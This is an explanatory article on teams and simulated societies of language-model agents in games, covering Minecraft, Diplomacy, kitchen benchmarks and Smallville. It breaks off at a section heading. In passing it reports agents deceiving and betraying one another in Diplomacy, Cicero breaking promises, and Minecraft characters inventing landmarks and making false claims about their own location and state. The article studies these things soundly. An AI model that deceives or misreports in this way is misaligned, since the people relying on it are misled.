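# Teams and societies of language-model agents in video games

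## How language models came to play games together

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to choose its actions in an environment. Since 2023, researchers have put groups of these agents into shared game worlds and studied whether they divide up work, share what they find, keep promises, make rules or deceive one another. The worlds include a restaurant kitchen, small simulated towns, the spaceship in Among Us and, in many studies, Minecraft. The number of agents in a world varies from two to several hundred.

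Games are convenient for studying teams of language-model agents because the software can record every move, the rules usually define success, and a team that fails does no damage outside the game. Researchers had also trained AI teams on games for years before language models arrived, so the newer work can be compared with earlier research.

### The loop

An agent has two parts, a model and the code around it. The code writes the prompt, stores notes and converts the model's text into moves the game accepts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the harness; another common name is scaffold.

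In Minecraft, players dig up, carry and place blocks in a randomly generated landscape. When an agent's character needs wood, the scaffold might send the model a description of the character's position, its empty inventory and an oak twelve blocks to the north. Some scaffolds send a screenshot instead. The model replies with an action or a short program. The game executes it and returns a result, such as three logs, or an error because a river blocks the way. The scaffold puts the result into the next prompt, and the loop repeats. The model retains nothing between calls, so anything the agent needs to remember must be in the prompt or in a file the scaffold can restore it from.

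In several of the Minecraft experiments, agents act through Mineflayer, an open-source JavaScript library that lets a program control a character. According to *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026), a program can use the library to read the character's health, inventory and surroundings, and to order basic actions such as walking to a point, digging, crafting or attacking. The library contains no strategy, so the agent must decide what to do and in what order.

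Playing through code is still different from playing at a screen. To chop down a tree, a human player has to recognise it in the picture, steer towards it and hold down the correct button. Mineflayer supplies the name and exact position of nearby blocks, including those hidden behind solid rock, and an add-on plans the walking route. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), notes that such an interface removes much of the uncertainty about movement and gives the agent knowledge that a keyboard-and-mouse player must acquire. In one study it cites, on the dungeon game NetHack, a library of ready-made code skills nearly tripled a model's progress compared with single keystroke-like actions, and cut the computing cost per game by 86%. Winning through code is therefore evidence of a team's planning and coordination, but very little evidence of its eyesight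 or dexterity.

### Two characters, wood and stone

Suppose an experimenter puts two characters, Ana and Ben, into the Minecraft landscape and asks them to fill a chest with ten logs and ten stones. They can't collect stone by hand, so one of them needs a pickaxe, and the first pickaxe has to be made from wood. Even this simple task requires the experimenter to make several choices, and each can lead to a different kind of failure.

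One design choice is who makes the decisions. A central planner is a single model that reads the whole situation and gives orders to both characters. It can avoid sending Ana and Ben to the same tree, but one mistake, such as believing Ben already has a pickaxe, misdirects the whole team. In a decentralised team, Ana and Ben each run on their own model. If Ana's model makes a mistake, Ben can carry on, but both may gather wood because each assumes the other is getting stone. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) adds independent agents, whose results are pooled at the end, and hybrids, in which a coordinator gives orders while the workers also talk to each other.

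The experimenter may also assign roles. If Ana gathers wood and Ben mines stone, they have nothing to negotiate, but Ben is idle until he has a pickaxe, and the wood supply stops if Ana falls into a ravine. Agents that choose their own roles can adjust to such problems, but they have to exchange messages and sometimes get in each other's way.

How agents communicate also matters. Over chat, Ana can announce that she has delivered the logs when she has not, or Ben can miss the message while he digs. A shared memory, meaning notes that both agents can read and write, remains after a conversation ends, but a note about what the chest contains can become outdated. Without a channel, Ben has to guess Ana's plan from her movements. Luo and colleagues report a comparison of communication formats in Mafia, a party game in which the majority tries to identify hidden adversaries. Letting all agents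 speak at once improved identification over silence in all nine group compositions tested, with 8 to 46 players. Making them take turns removed most of the gain. At 70 players, agents that read eight statements a day did worse than agents that read none.

How the players treat each other also depends on their goals. If their only goal is to fill the chest, Ana and Ben have no reason to mislead each other. If both benefit from the full chest but each may keep whatever else they gather, each would rather leave the slow digging to the other, and Ana might hold on to the pickaxe. If the first to bring both materials wins alone, Ben has a motive to lie about where the trees are.

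Finally, games differ in whether they wait for a model to respond. In turn-based play, Ben sees the outcome of Ana's move before he makes his own. In real time, Ana's model may send her to a tree that Ben cut down while the model was generating its response. Luo and colleagues describe a test of this difference on 60 tasks in six types of game. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, beat a faster decision model in five of the six types when the games paused for it. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and the faster model averaged 13.51. Programs reduce the problem because a character can keep acting on one piece of code while the model prepares the next.

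These choices interact, so it is hard to attribute a result to any one of them. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that a small variation in one agent's output affects everything the other agents do afterwards, and that a team may beat a single agent merely because several models use more computing power.

### Game teams before language models

Earlier AI teams were trained with reinforcement learning, in which a program plays a game repeatedly and adjusts its neural network to make rewarding moves more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that maps what a player observes to what it does.

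OpenAI Five, the best-known of these teams, played Dota 2, a video game in which two sides of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) ran five copies of one network, one per hero. The copies could not send each other messages, but each received nearly the same 16,000 or so values describing the game, along with a marker for its own hero. The network had trained over ten months, mostly by playing against itself. In April 2019 the team beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although the human side abandoned 3,140 of the games it lost. The system could handle only 17 of Dota's 117 heroes, and hand-written scripts handled some tasks, such as choosing the order in which heroes bought items.

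In the same year, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues had simple simulated figures play hide-and-seek in a yard with boxes and ramps (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). The hiders gained a point while all of them were out of sight and lost one when a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers' scoring was the reverse. Neither team earned points for touching objects. After about 25 million rounds, the hiders were barricading themselves behind boxes. About 75 million rounds later, the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls, and after another 10 million, the hiders were locking the ramps away at the edge of the yard. The researchers expected no further strategies. By 380 million rounds, however, seekers were climbing onto boxes and riding them to the shelter, which a quirk of the simulated physics allowed, and the hiders responded by locking every box before they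 built. The hiders also shared the work, with teams of two locking 25% more boxes than a lone hider and teams of three locking 36% more.

These teams had practised with copies of themselves, so their success did not show how well they would play with strangers. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) tested this with more than 80 scenarios, most of which put agents in a familiar world with some unfamiliar players. In one world, berries stop growing unless somebody takes time away from picking them to clean a river. Agents trained to maximise the group's total reward often did worse with unfamiliar players than agents trained to maximise their individual rewards. A policy trained in one world could not be used in another, because the observations and available actions differed.

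### Cicero

Playing well with human partners is especially difficult in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Players negotiate in private, make agreements that aren't binding, and then all reveal their orders at once. A program that learns only by playing against itself can develop habits that human allies find baffling. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reported this problem even in a version where players couldn't talk. An algorithm that had achieved superhuman results in two-player games did poorly when it played with several humans.

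Their answer, Cicero, joined a language model to a strategic planner. The language model had 2.7 billion parameters, and the team trained it further on human games from an online Diplomacy site, about 40,000 of which contained dialogue. On each turn the planner predicted what every player would do, given the board and the conversations so far. It assumed that player *i* chooses a policy π to maximise

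U(π) = u(π) − λ · D(π ‖ τ)

where u is the expected value of the policy against the other players' policies, τ is what a model of human play would do in that position and after that conversation, and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures the distance between the two. A large λ predicts a typical human, a small λ a ruthless optimiser. From these predictions the planner picked Cicero's own move and a move that it wanted from the partner. This pair, the "intent", went to the language model, which wrote a message to fit. A set of filters then threw out messages that were nonsense, contradicted the intent or gave away too much. The planner recomputed the intent after each message in or out, and at the end of the turn Cicero played the latest one.

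Cicero entered 40 games in an online league, where its 82 opponents did not know that they were playing a machine. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with their 12.4%, and it ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than one game. It was unusually frank for a Diplomacy player because it based its messages on the moves it planned to make. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which records the observations of Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, likewise describes an agent that generally did not lie about what it was doing. But its plan could change after every message, so Cicero could make a promise it meant to keep and break it minutes later.

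How much Cicero's messages contributed to its success is less clear. It evaluated them only in relation to the current turn's moves and did not model how conversation might build or damage a relationship over a whole game. Wongkamjan and colleagues later attributed its success mainly to strategy.

### General models take over

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) used general language models without special training. Its scaffold describes the board in text and lists the legal moves, so that any such model can negotiate and give orders. In the main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of the same small model. Even models as small as 24 billion parameters could finish complete games, at about a dollar per game. The play was rough, and the game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the orders, but the models made promises, schemed and betrayed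 one another.

This made experiments easier to run and broadened the questions researchers could study. A researcher with a scaffold can move the same model from Diplomacy to a cooking game in an afternoon, or put models from two companies in the same game. The agents coordinate in ordinary language, which people can read afterwards, whereas earlier teams that learned to communicate through self-play tended to develop codes that nobody could interpret.

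How well general models did compared with specialists depended on the game and on their partners. Van Duijn and colleagues review a benchmark of purely cooperative games from the GPT-4 era, several model generations ago. In Overcooked, where cooks share a kitchen they can all see, language-model agents without any training on the game matched or beat reinforcement-learning policies. In Hanabi, a card game in which each move depends on what a partner knows, the trained policies scored almost perfectly, while the best language-model agent reached about half the maximum. The trained policies did much worse with unfamiliar partners, a weakness that Melting Pot tests for, and the language models held up better.

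### Why Minecraft

Tasks in Minecraft form a long chain, with each step depending on earlier ones. A player needs a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, a stone pickaxe to mine iron, and an iron pickaxe to mine diamonds. Later steps lead to two other dimensions, the Nether and then the End, where the Ender Dragon lives. Players can work on any step alone or with others on the same server, and the server log records who reached each step and when. Experimenters can therefore set tasks that take two minutes or a whole day in the same game.

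Researchers have also built tools and benchmarks for Minecraft. In 2019 the MineRL project released recordings of human play and ran a competition to obtain a diamond. MineDojo, a benchmark from 2022, listed killing the dragon, starting with no items, among its most ambitious goals. Voyager, an agent from 2023, wrote Mineflayer programs and saved the successful ones in a library of skills. In October 2026 Faldor and colleagues reported that a team of four Gemini 4 agents had killed the dragon without human help.

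Because Minecraft is popular, language models have learned a great deal about it and Mineflayer from their training text, as Faldor and colleagues acknowledge of Gemini. Success in Minecraft therefore does not show that a model could master a game that was not in its training text.

### Emergent and seeded behaviour

Reports on agent societies often describe what the agents did as emergent. The word is useful only if it strictly means a pattern among agents that neither their instructions nor the game's code specified. Behaviour is seeded, by contrast, when the experimenters put it into a prompt, a character profile or a rule, and the agents then carried it out or spread it. Ana's woodcutting is seeded if the prompt makes her the woodcutter, but the division of labour is emergent if the prompt mentions only the chest and she and Ben decide between themselves who does what.

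The forts and box-riding in hide-and-seek are about as clear a case of emergence as exists, because the agents started untrained and the reward depended only on visibility. Emergence is rarely this easy to establish with language models. Duffy and colleagues found that one small model, Mistral-Small, ordered its units in Diplomacy to stay put 58.9% of the time, but only 24.1% of the time after three rounds of increasingly aggressive prompts. Someone who saw only the final games might have attributed the aggression to the model rather than the prompts. The betrayals are harder to classify because, although the basic prompts gave little instruction, Diplomacy rewards betrayal and the scaffold had each agent label the others on a scale from enemy to ally.

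Many cases mix seeded and emergent behaviour. In Smallville, a simulated town from 2023, a party grew out of an intention that the researchers had given to one resident. The four Gemini agents chose their own roles, but their instructions told them to record lessons in a shared memory, so the note-taking was seeded even where the contents were not. Behaviour can also come from training data, which neither definition covers. A model trained on thousands of pages of advice to Minecraft players may split up the work because the advice recommends it. Such behaviour still counts as emergent, since nobody in the experiment asked for it, but it is weak evidence that the agents invented anything. Researchers can expose a seeded pattern by rerunning the game without the suspect line in the prompt, but they have no equally easy test for what a model picked up in training.

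## One planner directing a kitchen: MindAgent and CuisineWorld

*MindAgent* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) was one of the earliest tests of a language model as the manager of a team. It put GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, in charge of two to four cooks in a virtual kitchen called CuisineWorld, which took many of its rules from the video game Overcooked. GPT-4 was the central planner, and the cooks had no models of their own. MindAgent is also the name of the scaffold around the model.

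### Orders, tools and deadlines

CuisineWorld is a text game that advances one time step at a time. The kitchen has a storage area for ingredients, a serving table and up to eight kinds of tool, such as a pan or a blender. There are 27 ingredients and 33 dishes. The dishes are grouped into 12 levels, mainly by the number of tools they require. Tuna sashimi only needs chopping, while pork pasta needs several tools.

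New orders arrive at a fixed interval. Each order has a lifetime, which is longer for complicated dishes. The team completes an order by putting the dish on the serving table and fails it if the lifetime runs out first. Several orders are usually open at once, so the team has to divide its cooks and tools among them.

At each step, the planner receives a description of where the cooks are, what they are holding, what each tool contains and which tools are in use. It replies with one command for every cook. A cook can go to a location, get an item, put down what it is holding, activate a tool or do nothing. To make sashimi, a cook goes to storage, gets the tuna, goes to the chopping board, puts the tuna down and activates the board. The cook ignores further commands until the chopping is finished, then takes the fish to the serving table. While the first cook is chopping, a good planner has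 another cook fetch ingredients for the next order. The game leaves out steering and collisions, so a cook can reach any location at any time.

The number of options grows exponentially with the number of cooks. In a small kitchen with two ingredients in storage, a serving table and two tools, a cook can go to four places, pick up four things (either ingredient or the contents of either tool), put things down in four places, activate two tools or wait. That makes 15 commands. Since the planner chooses for all the cooks, two cooks have 15 × 15 = 225 combinations, three have 3,375 and four have 50,625. In general, N cooks with k commands each have k^N combinations. Many of these are impossible at any given moment, because a cook with empty hands has nothing to put down, but the growth is still exponential. The game also executes commands in the order the planner lists them, so one cook can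 empty a tool before another fills it. Four commands can be listed in 24 orders, which brings the total for four cooks above 1.2 million for a single step.

Gong and colleagues describe the planner's task as an assignment problem. Let v be 1 if cook i works on subtask m of order p and 0 if not, and let u be the quality of that assignment minus its cost. The planner should choose the assignments that maximise

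Σ u(p, i, m) · v(p, i, m)

while giving each subtask to at most one cook and keeping the total working time within a limit. Computing the best answer exactly becomes impractical as orders accumulate. The formula is only a loose description of the game, since its time limit adds up the work of all the cooks as though they worked one after another. GPT-4 did not solve it as an equation either. It received the rules and rewards in words.

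### What MindAgent put around the model

MindAgent assembles a prompt for GPT-4 at every step. The prompt contains the recipes, the rules of the game, hints written by the researchers and a step-by-step demonstration of a dish that does not appear on the current level. It also includes the current state of the kitchen and a record of only the recent steps, because the full history would not fit.

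Code then extracts the commands from GPT-4's reply, which sometimes contains reasoning or apologies for earlier mistakes. A checker tests whether the commands are possible and returns an error message if they are not. If the planner gives two different commands to one cook, for example, the message is that "agent ids cannot be the same". The game also sends messages about successes, such as a cook collecting an item.

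MindAgent uses a central planner largely to save computation. If every cook had its own model, each step would take one call per cook, and every call would need its own copy of the recipes, rules and demonstration. The cooks would also have to tell each other what they were doing. A central planner needs only one call per step and can see everything, but this removes much of what makes teamwork difficult for people. The cooks in CuisineWorld never have to explain a plan to each other or guess what another cook knows. Gong and colleagues formulate the game as a single-agent decision problem.

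### The collaboration score

Almost any team can keep up when orders are rare. The researchers therefore ran each level at five order intervals, the longest three times the shortest, and averaged the completion rates. The result is the collaboration score:

CoS = (1/M) · Σ completedᵢ / (completedᵢ + failedᵢ)

where M is the number of intervals and i stands for each interval in turn.

On level 3, the orders are for salmon and tuna sushi. With two cooks, GPT-4 completed 10 of 26 orders at the shortest interval between orders. As the interval grew, it completed 10 of 17, 11 of 13, 12 of 12 and 11 of 11. The collaboration score is the average of these five completion rates, 0.764. With four cooks, the score was 0.848, and the largest gains were at the two shortest intervals, where they completed 16 of 27 and 16 of 19 orders.

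The collaboration score measures how much work gets done under pressure, not how much the agents collaborate. Two cooks who prepared whole dishes separately and never helped each other could score well. The experiments also never had GPT-4 direct a single cook, so they can't show how much a second cook added, let alone whether a team beats one agent given the same amount of computation.

### The results from 2023

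Averaged over the 12 levels, GPT-4's completion rates were as follows.

| Order interval | 2 cooks | 3 cooks | 4 cooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 31.8% | 36.8% | 34.9% |
| Second | 48.6% | 54.9% | 59.0% |
| Third | 70.9% | 79.1% | 78.5% |
| Fourth | 91.2% | 84.6% | 87.5% |
| Longest | 93.7% | 91.4% | 85.9% |
| Collaboration score | 0.673 | 0.694 | 0.692 |

Doubling the number of cooks from two to four raised the collaboration score by only 0.019. Extra cooks helped when the kitchen was busy and made things worse when it was quiet. Three cooks did best on seven of the twelve levels, four cooks on three, and two cooks on two. The 2023 paper nevertheless concluded that more agents generally meant better collaboration. In the conference version, also titled *MindAgent*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2024) wrote more cautiously that performance might drop beyond three cooks.

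Replays showed that GPT-4 sometimes overlooked the order at the top of the list until it expired. When a tool was still running, a cook would try to remove the food too early, fail, and then leave for another job instead of waiting. When several dishes were in progress, GPT-4 often assigned cooks to the wrong subtasks.

The scores are also noisy, since each is an average of only three games. On level 2, three cooks completed 17 of 33 orders at the shortest interval but only 4 of 24 at the next one, which should have been easier. The paper also gives two scores for GPT-4 with two cooks on level 3, 0.764 in one table and 0.686 in another, without explaining the difference. That 0.078 gap is nearly as large as the improvement from adding two more cooks on that level.

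Some differences were larger than this noise. On level 3, Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 0.31 with two cooks and 0.47 with four, while GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 completed no orders. The researchers had tuned the prompt for GPT-4 and Claude, although they report that tailoring it to the other models didn't help much. They also trained a conventional reinforcement-learning policy to direct two cooks, with rewards designed for this game. It completed 45.1% of the orders on level 1 and 59.8% on level 4, while GPT-4 completed 94.7% and 91.7% at the second-longest interval.

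Gong and colleagues tested which parts of the prompt mattered by removing or shortening them one at a time on level 3 with two cooks. Without feedback, the score fell from 0.764 to 0.311, and GPT-4 repeated the same mistakes for long stretches. Removing the hints lowered the score to 0.714, and cutting the demonstration to two steps lowered it to 0.710. These two drops are smaller than the unexplained gap between the two scores for the complete system, so only the effect of feedback is clear. The researchers chose level 3 because extra cooks reliably helped there, but on level 2 the score fell from 0.687 with two cooks to 0.505 with four.

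They then moved the system to Minecraft, where two characters named Alex and Steve had to kill animals, cook the meat in a furnace and put it in a chest. GPT-4 completed 19.5% of the tasks at the shortest interval and 83.3% at the longest, for a collaboration score of 0.581. The researchers supplied the Minecraft recipes, a new list of commands and the code to carry them out. They also changed the game so that killed animals and mined blocks reappeared nearby. The experiment shows that the scaffold could be adapted to another game, but Alex and Steve faced very little of the searching and travelling that ordinary Minecraft requires.

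### Was the cooperation emergent?

In *MindAgent: Emergent Gaming Interaction*, Gong and colleagues credit GPT-4 with "emergent zero-shot multi-agent planning". Zero-shot usually means that a model has seen no example of the task in its prompt. Their main evidence is the run with the two-step demonstration, which showed GPT-4 the format of the game but did not complete a dish. The prompt still included the recipes, rules, hints and feedback. A CuisineWorld recipe lists the ingredients, the tools and each intermediate product, which is most of a plan for cooking one dish.

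The recipes do not assign tasks to cooks, so GPT-4 had to work out who should do what when several dishes were due. It could also direct more cooks than its demonstration contained. On level 3, four cooks scored 0.851 after a demonstration with two cooks and 0.848 after one with four. The MindAgent paper suggests that GPT-4 may have split the four into two independent pairs, but does not report how often this happened. With three cooks, the two-cook demonstration lowered the score from 0.822 to 0.775.

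Even if GPT-4 regularly formed pairs of cooks, this would not be emergent behaviour in the sense of a pattern among agents, because one model wrote every command. The experiments are better evidence that a general model in 2023 could schedule unfamiliar work from written instructions, dividing it among the cooks, as long as it was told when a command had failed.

### Collab-Overcooked

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) objected in *Collab-Overcooked* that a single cook could complete many CuisineWorld tasks alone. In their game, two agents, Alice and Bob, work in separate halves of a kitchen with different tools and share only a counter, where they can leave things for each other. Only one of them knows the recipe, so they must talk as well as exchange ingredients. The MineCollab benchmark builds the same requirement into Minecraft tasks.

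To make baked pumpkin soup, Alice fetches a pumpkin, slices it and puts the slices and then a dish on the counter. Bob bakes the slices, cooks them in a pot, fills the dish and delivers it. If Bob has the recipe, he has to ask Alice for the slices, and she has to understand what he needs from her side of the kitchen. Both agents can see the state of the whole kitchen. In each turn, an agent writes an analysis, a plan and, if it needs help, a message that starts a conversation. As in MindAgent, the scaffold returns an error when an action is impossible.

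The 30 dishes fall into six levels of difficulty. A level 1 dish requires at least two collaborative actions and a level 6 dish requires 17. The agents have one and a half times the shortest possible time to finish.

Besides counting finished dishes, Sun and colleagues measured how the agents worked together. They wrote out the correct sequences of actions for each dish and compared them with what each agent did:

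TES = (1 + β²) · D / (m + β² · n)

This trajectory efficiency score depends on the number of steps in the reference sequence that the agent completed in the right order (D), the length of that sequence (m), and the number of actions the agent took (n). The researchers set β to 0.95. Alice's part of the soup has seven steps. If she completes them in seven actions, she scores 1, and if she needs ten actions, she scores 0.83. When a dish has several correct sequences, the score is based on the one that most closely matches the agent's actions.

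Progress completeness is the average of the two agents' scores, so an unfinished dish can still earn credit. Two other measures score requests and responses separately. Initiating capability is the proportion of required collaborations in which an agent asked for something that would advance the dish, and responding capability is the proportion in which the partner's response advanced it.

GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, finished 94% of the dishes on level 1, 86% on level 2, 68% on level 3, 34% on level 4, 2% on level 5 and 4% on level 6. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before responding, did best overall, but it used 18.6 times as many tokens (units of text) as GPT-4o and also declined sharply on the harder levels. Reasoning training did not always help. OpenAI's o1-mini, also trained this way, finished 70% of the dishes on level 1 and 2% on level 2. Five pairs of people,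 given ten seconds to think and communicate at each step, did consistently well on all six levels.

Most of the larger models were better at responding to requests than at making them. They requested ingredients too early or repeated requests their partner had already fulfilled, and these errors became more common later in a recipe. To test whether the later actions were simply harder, the researchers rearranged the recipes. The same actions succeeded more often near the beginning.

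Sun and colleagues traced part of the problem to attention, the weight a model gives to different parts of its prompt as it writes. In failed requests, the model tended to give too much attention to the recipe and too little to the rules for working together. When they adjusted the attention of two Qwen2.5 models to resemble that in successful cases, performance on previously failed cases improved by 35% to 64%. Since they kept the random seeds and settings fixed, this is good evidence that attention contributed to the failures. They also suggest that the bias comes from training on single-agent tasks, but this is more speculative.

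The conference version of *Collab-Overcooked* (2025) tests 13 models and again finds that they understood the goal well but were weak at starting collaboration and adapting to changes. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the low scores on the hardest levels may not reflect what current models can do.

Kitchen tests from 2026 focus more on the quality and speed of teamwork. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) extends Collab-Overcooked with kitchens where either agent can finish the dish alone. Researchers can then see whether agents cooperate when they don't have to, and whether successful teams also avoid wasted actions and respond promptly. In *ParaCook*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) test whether models can save time by planning several jobs in parallel. Models showed promise on abstract versions of the task that required only this high-level planning. *CollabBench* (2026) simulates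 partners with different playing styles and trains models to work with them. After this training, a small Qwen2.5 model was 19.5% more efficient across the benchmark's games.

### Playing with people

A simulated partner may be more patient or predictable than a person, so some researchers have tested these systems with human players. In MindAgent's study, 12 people played level 3 of CuisineWorld. Each played alone, with one, two or three cooks directed by GPT-4, and with cooks that chose valid actions at random. The order of the conditions varied. The game advanced only when the player submitted a move, so GPT-4's slow responses did not matter.

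People completed a larger share of orders with cooks directed by GPT-4 than alone (p < 0.001). They also enjoyed the game more and felt more productive. The average share was higher with two or three of these cooks than with one, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.774 and p = 0.231). Some players felt sidelined when there were more cooks, even though the team got more done.

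With so few players, the study could easily have missed a benefit from the extra cooks. The statistical test, reported as F(4, 55), also seems to treat the 60 results as if they came from 60 different people. That loses the main advantage of having everyone play every condition and usually makes real differences harder to detect. A player with a helper can also get more done than a player alone, so the comparison with playing alone shows that GPT-4's cooks were useful, but not that they coordinated especially well with the player.

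In *Collaborative Quest Completion with LLM-driven Non-Player Characters in Minecraft* (2024), Rao, Xu and colleagues at Microsoft studied a less structured form of cooperation by asking 28 people to complete a quest with two characters driven by GPT-4. Elena, a village healer, asks the player to rescue her friend Alaric from a floating island full of spiders. The player has to gather materials, build a path to the island, fight the spiders and find Alaric, who then wants his sword back from a chest guarded by zombies. The player learns these steps only by talking to the characters.

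GPT-4 could make the characters move, mine and hand over items, and Alaric could also fight. Their prompts gave them personalities, backstories, goals and limits. After every six turns of conversation, GPT-4 generated a new sub-goal to keep the character focused on the quest. The scaffold also reported whether an action had succeeded. An earlier system lacked this feedback, so its characters claimed to have handed over items they still held. The prompts forbade Elena and Alaric to talk to each other, so this was a test of two separate assistants, each working with a person.

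All 28 players spoke to Elena, 24 gathered materials, 18 built the path and 13 found Alaric. Only seven (25%) returned the sword. The characters answered questions about the game and helped some players mine or fight, but they had no vision and little information about their surroundings. Alaric insisted that he was standing next to a player when he was somewhere else, and he invented landmarks to guide another player to him. Elena denied that she was under attack after the game had reported her death.

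Players often made up for these gaps by warning the characters about monsters or describing what was happening. In one game, Alaric was stuck in a pit and asked the player to place blocks so he could climb out. The researchers had not scripted this request, although it followed a sub-goal GPT-4 had just generated. Rao and colleagues see such exchanges as a sign that people and language-model characters can complement each other. The exchanges also show how much of the work the human partner might have to do.

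In the survey afterwards, 88% of the players said the game was fun and 65% said they would play it again, while 44% rated the overall experience above average. The volunteers were company employees playing during working hours, and they had 30 minutes. Gathering materials and building the path took about ten minutes even for skilled players, so some ran out of time for reasons that had little to do with the characters. The study had no comparison group that attempted the quest with scripted characters or without help, so the completion rate cannot show whether GPT-4's characters made the quest easier or harder.

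## Simulated societies: Smallville and Project Sid

Two other early projects looked at how language-model agents behave when they live alongside each other without a job to finish, unlike the cooks in CuisineWorld and the characters in the Minecraft quest. Smallville (2023) was a town of 25 residents, built to test whether a language model could produce believable characters. Project Sid (2024) put hundreds of agents into Minecraft to see whether they would take up different occupations, obey laws and spread ideas. Both served as examples for later work. In *Emergence World*, a study of towns run by different models, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) still compare their platform with these two.

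### A town with 25 residents

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes Smallville, a simulated town that resembles The Sims, a video game about everyday life. The town has houses, shops, a cafe, a bar, a park and a college. Its residents all run on GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, but each has its own memory and makes its own decisions.

The researchers wrote a one-paragraph biography for every resident. John Lin, for example, runs the pharmacy, lives with his wife Mei and his son Eddy, and thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is kind. The software splits the paragraph at its semicolons and stores each phrase as one of John's first memories.

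At every time step, the game sends each resident a description of the people and objects nearby. The model outputs a sentence such as "Isabella Rodriguez is checking her emails", and the scaffold turns it into movement. To find a suitable place for the action, the scaffold prompts the model to choose a building, then a room, then an object. Residents who meet can stop and talk in ordinary English.

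After a day of this, a resident has far more memories than GPT-3.5 could process at once. Summarising them all made the answers vague. When the researchers asked Isabella, who works at the cafe, what she was passionate about, she talked about cleanliness and organisation if the model was given a summary of her whole life. With only the relevant memories, she talked about making people feel welcome and planning events.

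### How the scaffold chooses memories

The scaffold keeps all of a resident's memories in a list called the memory stream. Each entry has a description in English, the time of its creation and the time the scaffold last retrieved it. Before the model makes a decision, the scaffold scores every entry:

score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Before rescaling, recency is 0.995^h, where h is the number of game hours since the memory was last retrieved. The model rates each memory's importance from 1 to 10 when it enters the stream. Tidying a room got a 2, and asking a crush out got an 8. For relevance, the scaffold converts the memory and the current situation into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and measures how closely they point in the same direction (their cosine similarity). It then rescales each of the three values so that the lowest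 in the stream becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Park and colleagues set all three weights (α) to 1, so the highest possible score is 3.

Suppose somebody asks Maria Lopez, a student, about her plans for Valentine's Day. The scaffold last retrieved her memory of Isabella's invitation to a party 24 hours ago, so its recency is 0.995²⁴ = 0.887. If the values in her stream run from 0.786, for a memory untouched for 48 hours, to 1, rescaling gives

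(0.887 − 0.786) / (1 − 0.786) = 0.47

If the model rated the invitation 7 and her other memories have ratings from 1 to 9, the invitation's importance is (7 − 1)/(9 − 1) = 0.75. If no other memory is closer to the question, its relevance is 1, and its total score is 2.22. Her memory of brushing her teeth an hour ago might get 0.98 for recency, 0 for importance and 0.1 for relevance, a total of 1.08. The scaffold fills the prompt with the highest-scoring memories, so the prompt will probably include the invitation but not the memory of brushing her teeth.

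The rescaling makes a large difference because a memory loses only 11% of its raw recency score in a day. Without rescaling, this morning's memories would score almost the same on recency as yesterday's. Retrieving a memory also resets its recency, so memories that a resident uses often remain easy to find.

### Reflection and planning

Retrieval did not help the residents draw conclusions. When the researchers asked Klaus Mueller, another student, who he would choose to spend an hour with, he named Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he often passed but hardly knew.

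The scaffold therefore makes residents reflect. When the total importance of recent events passes 150, which happened two or three times a day, the scaffold gives the model the resident's latest 100 memories and asks for three questions those memories could answer. It retrieves memories for each question, and the model writes insights and lists the numbers of the supporting memories. One insight was that Klaus was dedicated to his research. The insights also go into the memory stream, so later reflections can build on them. With reflection, Klaus chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

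A model that chooses each action separately can make sensible choices that add up to an absurd day. Without a plan, Klaus would eat lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and at one o'clock. In Smallville, the model therefore first outlines the day in five to eight parts, then divides it into hours and finally into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. When a resident notices something, the scaffold prompts the model to decide whether to react. If John sees Eddy walking in the garden and decides to ask about his music, the scaffold rewrites the rest of John's plan from that moment.

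### Were the residents believable?

Park and colleagues tested the system by interviewing residents after two game days. The questions covered what they knew about themselves, what they remembered, their plans, their reactions ("Your breakfast is burning! What would you do?") and their opinions of others. One hundred people watched a replay of a resident's life and ranked five sets of answers from most to least believable. Four sets came from the full system and three ablations, which were versions with parts removed. Crowdworkers who had watched the same replays wrote the fifth set in the resident's voice. The researchers converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system for ranking video game players.

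| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 |
| Without reflection | 26.88 |
| Without reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| Without reflection, planning or observations | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the system with no memory. The researchers removed the parts one after another, so the test can't show what planning would contribute to a system that kept reflection. All the versions also answered from memories that the full system had gathered. Park and colleagues note that this probably understates the differences, because a resident without reflection or planning would have spent the two days differently.

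"Generative Agents" puts the gap between the best and worst systems at eight standard deviations, which makes it sound larger than it was. In TrueSkill, the standard deviation measures uncertainty about a rating, which shrinks as more people vote, rather than how much the answers varied. The crowdworkers were also an easy standard to beat, as the researchers acknowledge, because they had no special skill at writing or acting.

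### News, acquaintances and a party

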